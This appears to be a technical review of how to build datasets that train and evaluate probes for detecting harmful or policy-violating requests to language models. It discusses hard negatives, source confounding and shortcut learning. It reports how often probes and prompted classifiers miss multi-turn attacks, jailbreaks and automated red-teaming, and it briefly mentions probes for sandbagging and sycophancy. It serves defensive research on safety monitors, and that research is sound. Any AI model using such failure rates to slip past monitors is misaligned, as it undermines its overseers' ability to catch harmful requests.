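The 436 long attacks are those that remained out of 2,147 after the team removed any built from requests in the training data.

The paper's account of its data is not fully consistent. The training counts in the appendix add up to 3,175 without any hard negatives, although the main text says training included both types. The appendix also lists validation examples for several types that the main text excludes from validation. The study therefore doesn't show how many hard negatives a probe needs.

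The team deliberately made the distribution of prompts differ between splits. They took ordinary traffic from one Google product for training and from another for validation and testing. None of the ordinary validation prompts involved coding, while all of the ordinary test prompts did. No prompt appeared in more than one split. The test therefore measured how the probes handled new kinds of traffic as well as new examples.

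### What the errors show about coverage

The next table compares three classifiers. The "selected probe" is the design the team chose for its further experiments. It computes a weighted average of token scores within each short window of text and takes the highest average. Gemini 2.5 Flash is a language model prompted to classify the same requests. The mean-pooled linear probe is the simple averaging probe mentioned earlier.

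| Data | Error | Selected probe | Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | Mean-pooled linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | Flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% | 1.05% |
| Short hard negatives | Flagged | 6.71% | 14.09% | 11.41% |
| Multi-turn hard negatives | Flagged | 11.48% | 19.67% | 8.20% |
| Ordinary long prompts | Flagged | 1.23% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Short attacks | Missed | 8.58% | 8.58% | 13.69% |
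| Multi-turn attacks | Missed | 26.25% | 13.51% | 63.32% |
| Long attacks | Missed | 3.03% | 6.06% | 99.13% |
| Known jailbreaks | Missed | 2.41% | 8.74% | 70.48% |
| Automated red teaming | Missed | 42.46% | 20.65% | 47.56% |

Testing only on ordinary short prompts would have been misleading. The selected probe flagged short hard negatives almost ten times as often as ordinary short prompts, and multi-turn hard negatives about sixteen times as often. The test would also have made Gemini 2.5 Flash look better than the probe, because Gemini flagged fewer ordinary short prompts, even though it flagged about twice as many short hard negatives.

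Gaps in the probe's training data can't fully explain these errors. The team trained the probe on hard negatives but did not train the prompted Gemini model on any of this data, and both had trouble with hard negatives. These requests are harder to judge, and the team suspects that some labels are wrong. According to the main text, the validation data also contained no hard negatives, so false alarms on them could not influence the choice of threshold.

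The decimal places in the multi-turn percentages overstate their precision. The percentages are consistent with 61 multi-turn hard negatives, of which the probe flagged 7 and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 12. With so few examples, the probe's true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 22%, and Gemini's from 11% to 32%. The percentages for short hard negatives are consistent with a larger set of 149.

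The selected probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed the same share of short attacks, but the probe missed about twice as many multi-turn attacks as Gemini did. Thin training coverage may explain this gap, since the appendix lists only 41 multi-turn attacks in the training data, compared with 1,928 short ones. Gemini also did worse on multi-turn attacks than on short ones, so part of the difficulty comes from the conversations themselves. Retraining the same probe with several hundred multi-turn attacks would test whether coverage explains the gap.

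#### When architecture fills a gap in the data

Either adding long prompts to the training data or changing the probe's design can reduce the number of long attacks it misses. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, missed 87.88% of long attacks when trained on short prompts and 1.34% when trained with long prompts. The selected probe missed 3.03% without any long prompts in its training data, because its windows prevent harmless text elsewhere from diluting a harmful passage.

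Kramár and colleagues report that training on long prompts cost 22 times as much, so a developer can reasonably leave a training cell empty if the probe's design handles that form. Leaving the test cell empty is much riskier. Without long attacks in the test set, the team would not have discovered that the linear probe missed 99% of them.

A test needs examples of both labels for each form, because a probe can look excellent on one label and fail on the other. One of the other probes, which adds up the highest scores from 20 separate scoring functions, missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82.14% of the ordinary long prompts. The linear probe flagged only 0.5% of the ordinary long prompts but missed nearly every long attack.

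The team built all of this test set's long prompts from code, so the results don't show how well the probes would find an attack request inside a long legal document or a novel.

### Balancing the examples

A dataset can contain equal numbers of allowed and disallowed examples and still be unbalanced within a subject. In the phishing grid, 750 disallowed examples and 650 allowed ones are about phishing. Replacing those 650 with recipes would leave the class totals unchanged, but every phishing example would then be disallowed, so a probe could use the topic to predict the label. The developer therefore needs to check the balance within each subject, and preferably within each form.

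Adding more of the same data may not help. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on about a quarter of the available exchanges and found that using more did not improve it. They set the probe and two separate classifiers to each flag 0.1% of general conversations, but the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did. They suggest using data that better represents real traffic and synthetic examples that target the boundary between allowed and disallowed requests.

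#### Training proportions

The proportions in the training data don't need to match those in real traffic. Attacks make up 62% of the 3,175 training examples that Kramár and colleagues list. If only one request in 10,000 were an attack, a random sample of 3,175 requests would probably contain none.

Including extra disallowed examples mainly shifts the scores. Many probes output an estimated probability that a text is disallowed. The odds are that probability divided by the probability that it is allowed. If the developer changes the ratio of disallowed to allowed examples, but not the mix within each class, an ideal classifier's estimates change as follows:

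*log-odds in traffic = log-odds in training + log(traffic ratio) − log(training ratio)*

When the training set has equal numbers of disallowed and allowed texts, the ratio of disallowed to allowed is 1 and its natural logarithm is 0. If one request in 10,000 is disallowed in traffic, the logarithm of the ratio there is about −9.2. A text that the probe rates as 99% likely to be disallowed has log-odds of about 4.6 in training but about −4.6 in traffic, which is a probability of about 1%. The log-odds of every text shift by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same and the developer can correct for the shift by adjusting the threshold.

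Changing the mix of examples within a class changes how the probe ranks inputs. If the developer replaces recipes with staff handouts about phishing, the probe has to learn a different rule to separate the classes. If the training data lacks such handouts, adjusting the threshold can't make up for it.

#### Test proportions

It is best to report test errors for each cell, then weight them by the traffic the developer expects. The selected probe's false positive rate is 0.7% on ordinary requests and 6.71% on short hard negatives. If 98% of requests were ordinary and 2% resembled the short hard negatives, its overall false positive rate would be about 0.8%. At a security company where 60% of requests resembled the hard negatives, the same probe's rate would be about 4.3%.

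He and colleagues show that a probe's score can depend heavily on the choice of allowed examples. With Llama 3.1 8B, they tested their best chemistry probe on the same set of disallowed requests paired with different sets of allowed text. Its log-space AUROC was 99.87% when the allowed examples were school and college exam questions, but 68.00% when they were chemistry questions from real users. Testing only on exam questions would therefore make the probe look nearly perfect.

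### Covering languages

The dataset needs both allowed and disallowed examples in each language, for the same reason it needs both in every other form. If a developer translates only the disallowed requests into French, the probe can learn to flag text because it is in French.

Some evidence suggests that probes transfer well between languages. He et al. split a dataset of biology-related attacks and harmless conversations into English and non-English parts, then trained probes on Llama 3.1 with either English examples alone or the same number of examples from all languages. The softmax probe gives more weight to tokens with high scores. SC-TopK, the team's own design, looks for several passages that support the same verdict. The table gives AUROC as a percentage.

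| Probe | Training data | English test | Non-English test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | English only | 99.82 | 99.64 |
| Softmax | All languages | 99.75 | 99.77 |
| SC-TopK | English only | 99.88 | 99.66 |
| SC-TopK | All languages | 99.83 | 99.74 |

After training only on English, both probes still ranked nearly all non-English examples correctly. McKenzie and colleagues similarly found that language had no significant effect on accuracy when they trained on examples in English, French, German or Hindi and tested on other languages. However, all their examples came from the same synthetic dataset.

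The English-only softmax probe fell 0.18 points short of a perfect AUROC on English and 0.36 points short on other languages. The shortfall is tiny in both cases, but twice as large on other languages. We can't tell from these results how many false alarms non-English speakers would face at a useful threshold.

Probes with an AUROC of 99.64% can make very different errors, as the two probes with an AUROC of 0.95 did. If 0.36% of the allowed examples score above every disallowed one, a threshold that keeps false positives at 0.1% catches no breaches. An AUROC of 99.64% guarantees only that the probe catches at least 64% of breaches at a false positive rate of 1%.

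He and colleagues chose standard AUROC because they wanted to know whether the probe had learned a concept of harm that holds across languages, and they did not optimise for very low false positive rates. That was reasonable for their question, but a developer who wants to deploy the probe also needs results at low false positive rates.

The test data was also fairly easy. Its allowed examples came from general chatbot conversations, so few are likely to be hard negatives about biology. With the same language model, SC-TopK reached a log-space AUROC of 96.00% on this dataset but 68.29% on a set of biology conversations with both breaches and allowed discussions. The language experiment did not use that harder set. It also grouped all non-English languages together, which could hide poor performance in a language with few examples.

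A developer can start by collecting hard negatives in each language the product supports, preferably from native speakers, since translations may miss how people phrase such questions. To claim a false positive rate below 0.1% for French, the developer would need the roughly 3,000 allowed test examples mentioned earlier to be in French.

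## Why would a probe learn the topic instead of the policy?

If nearly every phishing example in a training set is disallowed, a probe that flags everything about phishing fits the labels almost as well as one that follows the policy, so learning the policy would reduce the training loss only slightly. The size of that reduction depends on how many allowed examples are also about phishing, and a developer can calculate it.

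### How far the subject alone can get

Suppose half of a training set is disallowed and half is allowed. Every disallowed example is about a subject *T*, such as phishing, and so is a share *q* of the allowed examples. A rule that flags everything about *T* gets all the disallowed examples right and a share 1 − *q* of the allowed ones, so its accuracy is:

*½ × 1 + ½ × (1 − q) = 1 − q/2*

A disallowed text is about *T* with probability 1, and an allowed text with probability *q*. By Bayes' rule, learning that a text is about *T* therefore multiplies the odds that it is disallowed by 1/*q*, which adds ln(1/*q*) to the log-odds.

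| Share of allowed examples about *T* (*q*) | Accuracy of the subject rule | Added to the log-odds | Share of the training loss removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 99% | 3.9 | 93% |
| 50% | 75% | 0.69 | 31% |
| 100% | 50% | 0 | 0% |

The last column uses log loss, which most linear probes are trained to minimise. It is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the probe gives the correct label. A probe that always answers 50% has a loss of 0.69. At *q* = 2%, the best probe that uses only the subject has a loss of about 0.05. In a set of 2,000 examples, it misclassifies only 20, all staff handouts, and these are the only examples that push training towards features other than the subject.

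The calculation assumes that the two classes are the same size, the labels are correct, the subject is obvious from the text, and every disallowed example is about *T*. Relaxing the last assumption changes little. If 10% of the disallowed examples are about something else, the subject rule is still 94% accurate at *q* = 2%, and being about *T* still adds 3.8 to the log-odds. Not being about *T* subtracts 2.3, so a phishing request that the probe doesn't detect as phishing starts with odds of about one to ten of being disallowed.

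The developer can fix this and still keep the recipes. For example, the dataset could contain 1,000 disallowed phishing requests, 1,000 allowed texts about phishing and 8,000 allowed texts about other things. Although the subject rule is 90% accurate on this set, a text about phishing is now equally likely to be allowed or disallowed, so the optimiser has 1,000 errors left to reduce instead of 20.

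### Tests that share the shortcut

Machine-learning researchers knew about this problem well before anyone built safety probes. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes image classifiers that recognise cows on grass but not on a beach, because most cows in the training photographs stood on grass.

A random split into training and test data can't reveal a shortcut like this. If 2% of the allowed examples in the whole dataset are about phishing, roughly 2% of those in the test set will be too, and the subject rule will also score about 99% there.

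Geirhos and colleagues also describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan. Since some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others, it could predict pneumonia reasonably well from the hospital alone.

### When the two labels come from different places

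Safety datasets often have a version of the hospital problem, which we call source confounding. Developers take disallowed prompts from one collection and allowed prompts from another, so anything that identifies the collection also predicts the label. For example, *Reflex-Guard* (2026) trained a prompt classifier on 13,000 harmful prompts from Anthropic's red-teaming data and 13,000 benign ones from AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions. The harmful test prompts came from other collections, but the benign ones again came from AlpacaEval. A classifier that had only learned to recognise AlpacaEval could do well on both halves of the test.

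Probe research uses similar data. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) trained 55 linear probes, one for each kind of harm. The harmful examples were ten prompts per kind from a collection of harmful questions, and the safe examples were ten prompts from Alpaca, a separate instruction dataset. High accuracy on held-out prompts from the same two collections doesn't show whether a probe detects harm or which collection a prompt came from.

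Weak cues such as length, grammar and style can add up to a strong one. Suppose that short prompts, prompts that begin with "How" and prompts without a polite opening are each twice as common in the disallowed collection as in the allowed one. Each cue adds ln 2, or 0.69, to the log-odds that a prompt is from the disallowed collection. If the cues are independent within each collection, having all three multiplies the odds by eight, even though none of them is relevant to the policy. Related cues, such as length and politeness, would add less.

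*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combined 18 datasets of ordinary prompts and attacks on language models. Six contained only malicious prompts, and five contained only benign ones. Using activations from a single layer of Llama 3.1 8B, a linear classifier could identify which dataset a prompt came from with 86% to 89% accuracy.

Fomin then trained probes to detect malicious prompts. On the same model, the AUROC was 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets, but 0.912 when each test dataset was left out of training. Across four models, the AUROC dropped by 8.0 to 16.5 points.

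Source confounding is a plausible cause, but the experiment doesn't prove it. A new dataset can also contain new kinds of attack, and the gap was large even on datasets with both labels. When Fomin disabled 14 features that looked like shortcuts, the AUROC barely changed because other features compensated. Removing the directions that best identified the datasets made the probe slightly worse on unseen datasets, so deleting the source signal afterwards is unlikely to be a reliable fix.

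#### One source can still leave traces

Having the same people or the same model write the examples for both labels removes the difference between collections, but the phrasing may still differ between labels.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues found a clear case of this in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018). Crowd workers had read a sentence and written three more: one that must be true given the first, one that might be true, and one that must be false. Labeling a new sentence correctly should require reading the original. But a simple text classifier given only the new sentences was right 67% of the time on one dataset, where always guessing the most common label would give 34%.

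The workers repeatedly used the same tricks. They often made a sentence false by adding "no" or "nobody", and made one only possibly true by adding a purpose, which also made it longer. Some of these habits may have come from the example in the instructions.

A phishing dataset could have the same problem. If the instructions ask for allowed versions of disallowed requests, many writers will add "for a training course", and a probe can learn to allow any request that contains that phrase.

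Deleting the affected examples can create a new cue. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if you remove every false sentence containing "no", the word then appears mostly with the other two labels. They suggest balancing such cues across labels instead. For the phishing data, that means adding disallowed requests that also claim to be for a training course but whose details contradict that claim.

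### Why a linear probe follows the strongest signal

The activations may contain exactly the distinction the policy needs, and a probe can still ignore it. A small example with two numbers per activation shows why. The first number depends on the subject and the second on whether the text breaks the policy:

| Text | Activation | In the training data? | Score with weights (4, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
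| Phishing request | (2, 0.5) | Yes, disallowed | 8.5 |
| Recipe | (−2, −0.5) | Yes, allowed | −8.5 |
| Staff handout | (2, −0.5) | No | 7.5 |

A simple way to train a linear probe is to subtract the average allowed activation from the average disallowed one and use the result as the weights. In this example, the weights are (4, 1). The probe separates its training data perfectly, but it gives the handout almost the same score as the phishing request. Weights of (0, 1) would classify all three texts correctly, but the training data gives no reason to choose them over (4, 1).

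In general, if *t* is the distance by which the subject shifts the activations and *p* is the distance by which the policy distinction shifts them, the handout's score is:

*½(t² − p²)*

With *t* = 4 and *p* = 1, this is 7.5. The probe follows whichever difference is larger.

Logistic regression, the usual method for training linear probes, has the same bias. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) explains why. When a linear rule can separate the training data perfectly, logistic regression with a very small penalty on large weights approaches the rule that separates the examples by a fixed margin with the smallest possible weights. In the example above, changing the score by 1 takes a weight of 0.25 on the subject but 1 on the policy distinction. The penalty squares the weights, so it is 16 times as large for the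 policy distinction.

A few counterexamples may not stop a probe from relying on the topic. Holstege and colleagues simulated 1,000 examples with a relevant feature and a misleading one that was five times as large and agreed with the label 90% of the time. When the data also had many dimensions of random noise, the classifier relied on the misleading feature and used the noise to fit the exceptions. A probe with thousands of weights could memorise 20 staff handouts in the same way and reach perfect training accuracy without learning what makes a handout allowed.

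A probe can also keep using a shortcut if training stops early. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) describes a dataset on which a linear classifier should eventually stop using the misleading feature, but the classifier still gave that feature weight after long training.

#### Is the policy distinction there to be found?

Better data can only help if the activations contain the relevant distinction, and evidence from image models is encouraging. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained networks to tell waterbirds from landbirds using pictures that showed 95% of the birds against the matching background. Accuracy was 73.8% on the worst combination of bird and background. With plain grey backgrounds, the same network's worst-group accuracy was 93.7%. The network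 had learned what the birds looked like, but its final layer gave too much weight to the background.

Retraining only a network's final layer on a small set with balanced backgrounds can correct much of its reliance on backgrounds. Training a linear probe is very similar, since it fits one layer on top of a network that doesn't change. But Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested the method on medical data and found that it was still susceptible to misleading cues. A language model may also represent harmfulness in general without representing a particular policy's exception for staff exercises.

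### Measuring which feature wins

Researchers have tested which of two text features a probe on a language model follows when both predict the label equally well. They used 37 features with two values each, such as Spanish or English, code or prose, and harmful or benign advice. They paired features so that the two agreed perfectly in the training data. For example, a probe might see only Spanish code with one label and English prose with the other. They then tested the probe on English code and Spanish prose, where it had to follow either the language or the presence of code.

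They did this for 663 pairs of features, mostly with Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. Another language model wrote the passages, using the same pool of topics for both classes. The probes averaged the activations over each passage.

The researchers could give each feature a single number, its strength, and use the difference between two features' strengths to predict which one the probe would follow, much as chess ratings predict the winner of a game. These predictions were right 96.5% of the time on pairs they had not used to calculate the strengths. A feature's strength closely tracked how much the feature changed the average activation, as in the two-number example above.

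The strongest features included language and the replacement of some letters with digits, while harmfulness, lying and flattery were among the weakest. Making the weaker feature more extreme, for example by turning every sentence into an obvious lie, changed which feature was stronger in only one of the 663 pairs. Telling the model which feature to attend to also had little effect on the probes, though it often worked when the researchers fine-tuned the whole model. Adding counterexamples to the training data did help, and their number mattered more than their share of the data.

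These results suggest that a developer should be especially careful about cues that run through the whole text, such as language or style, because they can easily outweigh harmfulness. But averaging over tokens probably favours such cues, and a different aggregation rule might change the ranking. The harmful passages also contained bad advice rather than requests for something a policy forbids. An AI system did much of the work, and the author put the chance that the overall story is correct at around 80%. Similarly, *False Sense of Security* (2025) concludes from experiments that probes for harmful requests rely mainly on superficial patterns.

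### When the subject is a legitimate signal

Removing every cue that correlates with the label would be a mistake. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) contrasts two definitions of a spurious correlation, one that includes any single word that predicts the label and one based on causes. In a review that reads "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" may predict a positive rating, but only "amazing" expresses an opinion.

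The causal definition is more useful for a safety probe because a policy determines which features matter. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) further distinguishes features that are irrelevant to the label, such as punctuation in a review, from features that are necessary but not sufficient to determine it, such as the word "not", whose effect depends on the rest of the sentence. A classifier should ignore punctuation but learn how "not" combines with its context.

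The same distinction tells a developer what to do about each cue:

| Cue | Role under the policy | What the dataset needs |
|---|---|---|
| Length, grammar or source | Irrelevant | A similar mix for both labels |
| The word "phishing" | Irrelevant, since a breach can omit it and a handout can use it | Both labels with and without the word |
| A message that asks for a password, under the phishing policy | Necessary but not sufficient | Fake messages, and mock messages for staff exercises |
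| Gambling, in a homework app that bans the subject | Sufficient | Allowed texts on nearby subjects, such as probability exercises with dice |

In the homework app, no allowed example is about gambling, so *q* is zero and the subject rule is 100% accurate. This is correct because the policy restricts the subject itself. Adding gambling questions that seem harmless and labelling them as allowed would train the probe to miss questions that the policy forbids.

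A request's topic can be useful evidence of a policy breach even when it doesn't prove one. Suppose that in every 10,000 requests, one is a phishing attempt and ten are allowed requests about phishing. Knowing that a request is about phishing raises the probability of a breach from 0.01% to about 9%. That may justify checking the request with a better classifier, but a probe that blocked every such request would be wrong ten times out of eleven.

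## What have experiments found that harmfulness probes rely on?

Nearly every experiment on this question has found that probes trained on public collections of harmful and ordinary prompts rely heavily on wording. Researchers disagree about what else these probes detect, and about whether the problem comes from the probes or the data. Most of the experiments labeled prompts "harmful" or "harmless" without a written policy and took the two classes from different collections, so harmfulness was probably confounded with source.

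### High accuracy that doesn't carry over

The most detailed evidence comes from *False Sense of Security*, by Wang, Wei and colleagues, first released in September 2025 and published in the Findings of ACL in July 2026. The researchers paired one collection of harmful prompts with one of ordinary prompts, using at most 500 from each. The harmful collections included AdvBench, HarmBench, BeaverTailsEval and ForbiddenQuestions, and the ordinary ones included Alpaca and Dolly. The probe was a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible gap, and it used the last layer's activation at the last token of each prompt.

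Accuracy was about 98% or more on held-out prompts from the same two collections. The researchers then trained probes on Alpaca and one harmful collection, and tested them on collections not used in training. The table gives the range of accuracy across seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters.

| Harmful training data | Held-out prompts, same collections | Dolly (ordinary) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
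|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.2–100% | 79.2–87.6% | 10.5–30.5% | 12.1–43.4% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8–99.4% | 89.0–95.2% | 0.0–7.5% | 0.4–15.2% |

Each unseen collection has only one label, so accuracy on AdvBench is the share of its harmful prompts that the probe flags. In 9 of the 14 combinations of model and training data, the probe flagged a larger share of Dolly's ordinary prompts than of HarmBench's harmful ones. Probes on larger models weren't reliably better. After training on BeaverTailsEval, the probe on Llama 3.1 70B flagged 16.7% of AdvBench, while the probe on the 8B version flagged 41.7%.

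The form of the prompts may explain part of this. Alpaca consists mostly of instructions, while ForbiddenQuestions, as its name suggests, consists of questions. A probe can fit that data by flagging questions and passing instructions. Such a probe would pass AdvBench, which consists of instructions. Prompt form can't be the only cue, because Dolly contains many questions and these probes passed at least 89% of its prompts.

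### Changing the content but keeping the phrasing

Word counts alone can be enough to classify prompts accurately when the training and test prompts come from the same collections. Wang and colleagues trained a Naive Bayes classifier, which counts how often each word or short sequence of words occurs in each class and combines the evidence. Its accuracy on held-out prompts was between 84% and 100%, and above 95% for most combinations. The words are therefore enough to separate the collections, but a probe could reach the same accuracy without relying on them.

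To find out what the probes relied on, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in harmful prompts with harmless ones that looked or sounded similar, keeping the grammar and length the same, and then rephrase the resulting prompts. A probe that detects harm should classify both versions as harmless.

| Content | Accuracy with the original phrasing | Accuracy after rephrasing |
|---|---|---|
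| Harmful | 98.6–100% | Not tested |
| Harmless | 8–37% | 82.7–100% |

The probes wrongly flagged 63% to 92% of the harmless prompts that kept the phrasing of harmful ones, but no more than about 17% after rephrasing. The experiment didn't include rephrased harmful prompts, so it doesn't show whether rephrasing can also make the probes miss harmful content.

Some replacements were also oddly worded. The instructions to GPT-4o included "lauder clothes" as a substitute for "launder money", and one example of a cleaned prompt in the paper is "How to make a bread". A language model might treat some of these as misspellings of the harmful original, so the "harmless" label may be wrong in those cases.

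This objection doesn't apply to the 250 harmless prompts with alarming words in the XSTest dataset, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", because they are normal sentences. The probes still flagged 40% to 80% of them.

### Is the failure inherent in probing?

Wang and colleagues conclude that learning superficial patterns is "inherent to the probing paradigm". Their main evidence is that other classifiers failed too. On Gemma 3 4B, logistic regression and a small neural network also reached 99% accuracy on familiar data, then fell to between 23% and 30% on the cleaned prompts. Probing the first or middle layer didn't solve the problem, nor did using models without instruction tuning.

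But all of these probes were trained on data in which no harmless prompt was phrased like a harmful one. Training on such data doesn't penalize a probe for relying on phrasing, whatever the classifier or layer, so the results only show what probes learn from this kind of data. To test whether the failure is inherent to probes, the researchers could have added half of the cleaned prompts to the training data, labelled harmless, and tested on the other half.

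Marios Tsatsos ran a similar test in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. He used XSTest, which also contains 200 harmful prompts that use the same alarming words as the harmless ones. He divided the prompts into eight groups, each with harmless prompts and their harmful counterparts, then trained probes on seven groups and tested them on the eighth. For comparison, he trained text-only classifiers, the best of which counted short sequences of characters.

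The probes' AUROC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than that of the best text-only classifier, so they must have used something in the activations that the classifier couldn't get from the words. On a separate set of 1,319 harmless prompts that sound harmful, 655 toxic prompts and 500 prompts from Alpaca, the probes' advantage ranged from 0.03 to 0.20 across models. Training on prompts with shared vocabulary seems to help, but 450 prompts weren't enough to make the benefit reliable.

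#### The model can tell when asked

When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether prompts were harmful, the models were right 96.5% to 100% of the time on Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench. Probes on the same models had missed most of the harmful prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench. The researchers didn't report the models' results for the cleaned prompts or XSTest, where a prompt's wording conflicts with its meaning.

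Harmfulness may be easier to read from a model's activations when the model is instructed to classify the prompt. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, added a short instruction after the user's message telling the model to name the message's class, and trained the probe on the activation at the end of that instruction. They tested three models on nine collections of attacks, leaving each collection out of training in turn. AUROC improved in 22 of the 27 cases. The largest average gain for a model was about 4 points. On HarmBench, the probe for Llama 3.1 8B improved from 81 to 91 out of 100.

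Asking for the label "A" or "B" improved the ranking about as much as asking for "malicious" or "benign", while an instruction to read the message carefully helped little on average. So the request to classify seems to matter more than the criterion. David and Fomin don't claim that their probes detect actual harmfulness.

#### More varied training data

Training on more collections may also help. One of Fomin's experiments with 18 datasets resembled that of Wang and colleagues, using the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, and activations from the last layer at the end of the user's message. His probe classified 43% of HarmBench correctly after training on all the other collections. The probes that Wang and colleagues trained on just two collections classified 7.5% and 29% correctly.

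The comparison isn't exact, because the classifiers and possibly the choice of HarmBench prompts differed. Fomin's result also rose to 65% when he used the last formatting token before the model's answer, so at least some of the failure depends on where the probe reads the activations. That probe still missed about a third of the HarmBench prompts.

### How much could the threshold explain?

Wang and colleagues reported accuracy at a fixed threshold but not AUROC, which measures ranking and doesn't depend on a threshold. If all the scores on new data were lower than in training, a probe could miss every harmful prompt and still rank them all above the harmless ones, in which case a lower threshold would correct the errors.

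Their results show how far this explanation can go. After training on ForbiddenQuestions, the probe on Llama 3.1 70B flagged 0.4% of AdvBench and 5.4% of Dolly. In the best case, the remaining 99.6% of AdvBench scored just below the threshold, but above all the Dolly prompts that the probe passed. The AUROC for AdvBench against Dolly would then be:

*0.004 × 1 + 0.996 × 0.946 ≈ 0.95*

The same figures are consistent with an AUROC close to zero, so we can infer very little from accuracy about the overall ranking, though we can infer more about performance at low false positive rates. Even in the best case, a developer couldn't catch more than 0.4% of AdvBench without flagging at least 5.4% of Dolly. Changing the threshold might make the probe look much better, but wouldn't make it useful when almost all traffic is innocent.

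### When removing words reverses the ranking

*The Illusion of Intent*, a paper listed by the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, reports an even larger drop. Removing the words that best predicted the label reduced the probes' AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10 on several language models. The paper presents this as evidence that the probes relied on surface cues instead of intent.

The drop shows that the probes depended on those words, but the AUROC would be about 0.5 if the signal had disappeared. An AUROC below 0.10 means that harmful prompts scored lower than harmless ones more than 90% of the time, so reversing the sign of every score would give an AUROC above 0.90. The activations still separated the two classes very well, but the probes ranked them in the wrong order.

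This can happen if the remaining words point in the opposite direction. Suppose a probe simply adds up a score for each word:

| Prompt | Words that suggest harm (+3 each) | Other words (−0.5 each) | Original score | Score after removing the harmful-sounding words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2 | 4 | 4 | −2 |
| Harmless | 0 | 2 | −1 | −1 |

Once its telltale words are gone, the harmful prompt scores lower than the harmless one because it has more ordinary words. If every pair followed this pattern, the AUROC would fall from 1 to 0.

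Removing words can also change the correct label. If someone deletes "poses as the bank" and "password" from a phishing request, what remains may not ask for anything harmful. The test would then count a probe's correct low score as an error. Comparing harmful and harmless prompts that share vocabulary avoids this problem because every prompt remains intact. The paper makes this comparison and reports further weaknesses in standard probes, which motivated a paired training method called Contrastive Intent Probing.

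In *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, researchers removed textual evidence of three other behaviours: sandbagging (deliberately performing badly), sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and bias. AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points. Losing all useful information can only lower a perfect probe's AUROC from 100 to 50, so a fall of more than 90 points means that something else changed as well.

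### High scores from an untrained model

Maruyama and Pace found that probes on a language model at the very start of training separated harmful from ordinary prompts with an AUROC of about 0.9. The model's weights were still random, so the probes could not have relied on anything it had learned about harm.

One study examined 39 checkpoints (copies saved at different stages of training) of the open model OLMo 3 7B. The harmful prompts came from seven categories of BeaverTails, with up to 1,000 training prompts in each, and the harmless ones came from Alpaca. At every checkpoint, the study used the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts as a linear probe.

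Even a model with random weights gives different words different activations. If two collections use different words, their average activations will also differ, and a probe can exploit that difference. A high AUROC on this kind of data is therefore no evidence that the model has learned a concept of harm. Probes don't always score high on an untrained model, though. In the same study, a probe for true and false statements about cities scored much lower at first and improved gradually as the model trained.

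Maruyama and Pace then had a language model paraphrase the test prompts. AUROC at the early checkpoints fell to between 0.6 and 0.8, but it was high again by the end of training. The finished model's activations apparently contain information about harm that doesn't depend on specific words, and even a probe trained on BeaverTails and Alpaca can use some of it.

This partly fills the gap in the rephrasing experiment by Wang and colleagues, because it tests harmful content in new wording. However, the rewritten prompts may have contained new cues, because the instructions required only the harmful prompts to match the training data in length and punctuation.

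The OLMo study also used the cleaned and rephrased prompts from Wang and colleagues, this time measuring AUROC. When the original harmful prompts were compared with cleaned harmless ones, probes on the untrained model scored near chance, at roughly 0.5 to 0.7, and scores generally improved with training. With the rephrased harmless prompts, some early checkpoints again had surprisingly high scores. Rephrasing only the harmless prompts makes the two classes differ in style, which gives the probe another shortcut. The high accuracy that Wang and colleagues found after rephrasing may therefore be weak evidence that their probes recognise harmless content.

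To check their method, Maruyama and Pace shuffled the training labels 20 times. The average AUROC was 0.512, as expected, but at later checkpoints individual runs could score much higher or lower. The activations already separate harmful from harmless prompts strongly, so if chance puts slightly more harmful prompts under one label, the probe can learn that distinction, in a direction that depends on which label has more. Repeating an experiment several times can therefore help researchers avoid drawing false conclusions from an unusual score.

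This study deserves less weight than a reviewed paper, and the researchers describe it as exploratory. The forum LessWrong automatically rejected the post under its rule against text written or edited with language models, but that rule concerns the writing, so the rejection isn't evidence against the measurements.

### Why another comparison looks much better

*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) reports much better results on unseen data. The paper compares six ways of fitting a probe on 12 small models from four families. The best method, which needed only 100 prompts from AdvBench and 100 from Alpaca, had an average AUROC of 0.982 and caught 79.7% of harmful prompts at a 1% false positive rate. Without retraining, it reached an AUROC of 0.961 on HarmBench against Alpaca.

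This doesn't directly contradict the low HarmBench accuracy in *False Sense of Security*, which was measured at a fixed threshold, while this result measures ranking. The training data also differed, and AdvBench may resemble HarmBench more closely than ForbiddenQuestions does. Llorente-Saguer also took the maximum of each activation value across the whole prompt, while *False Sense of Security* used only the last token.

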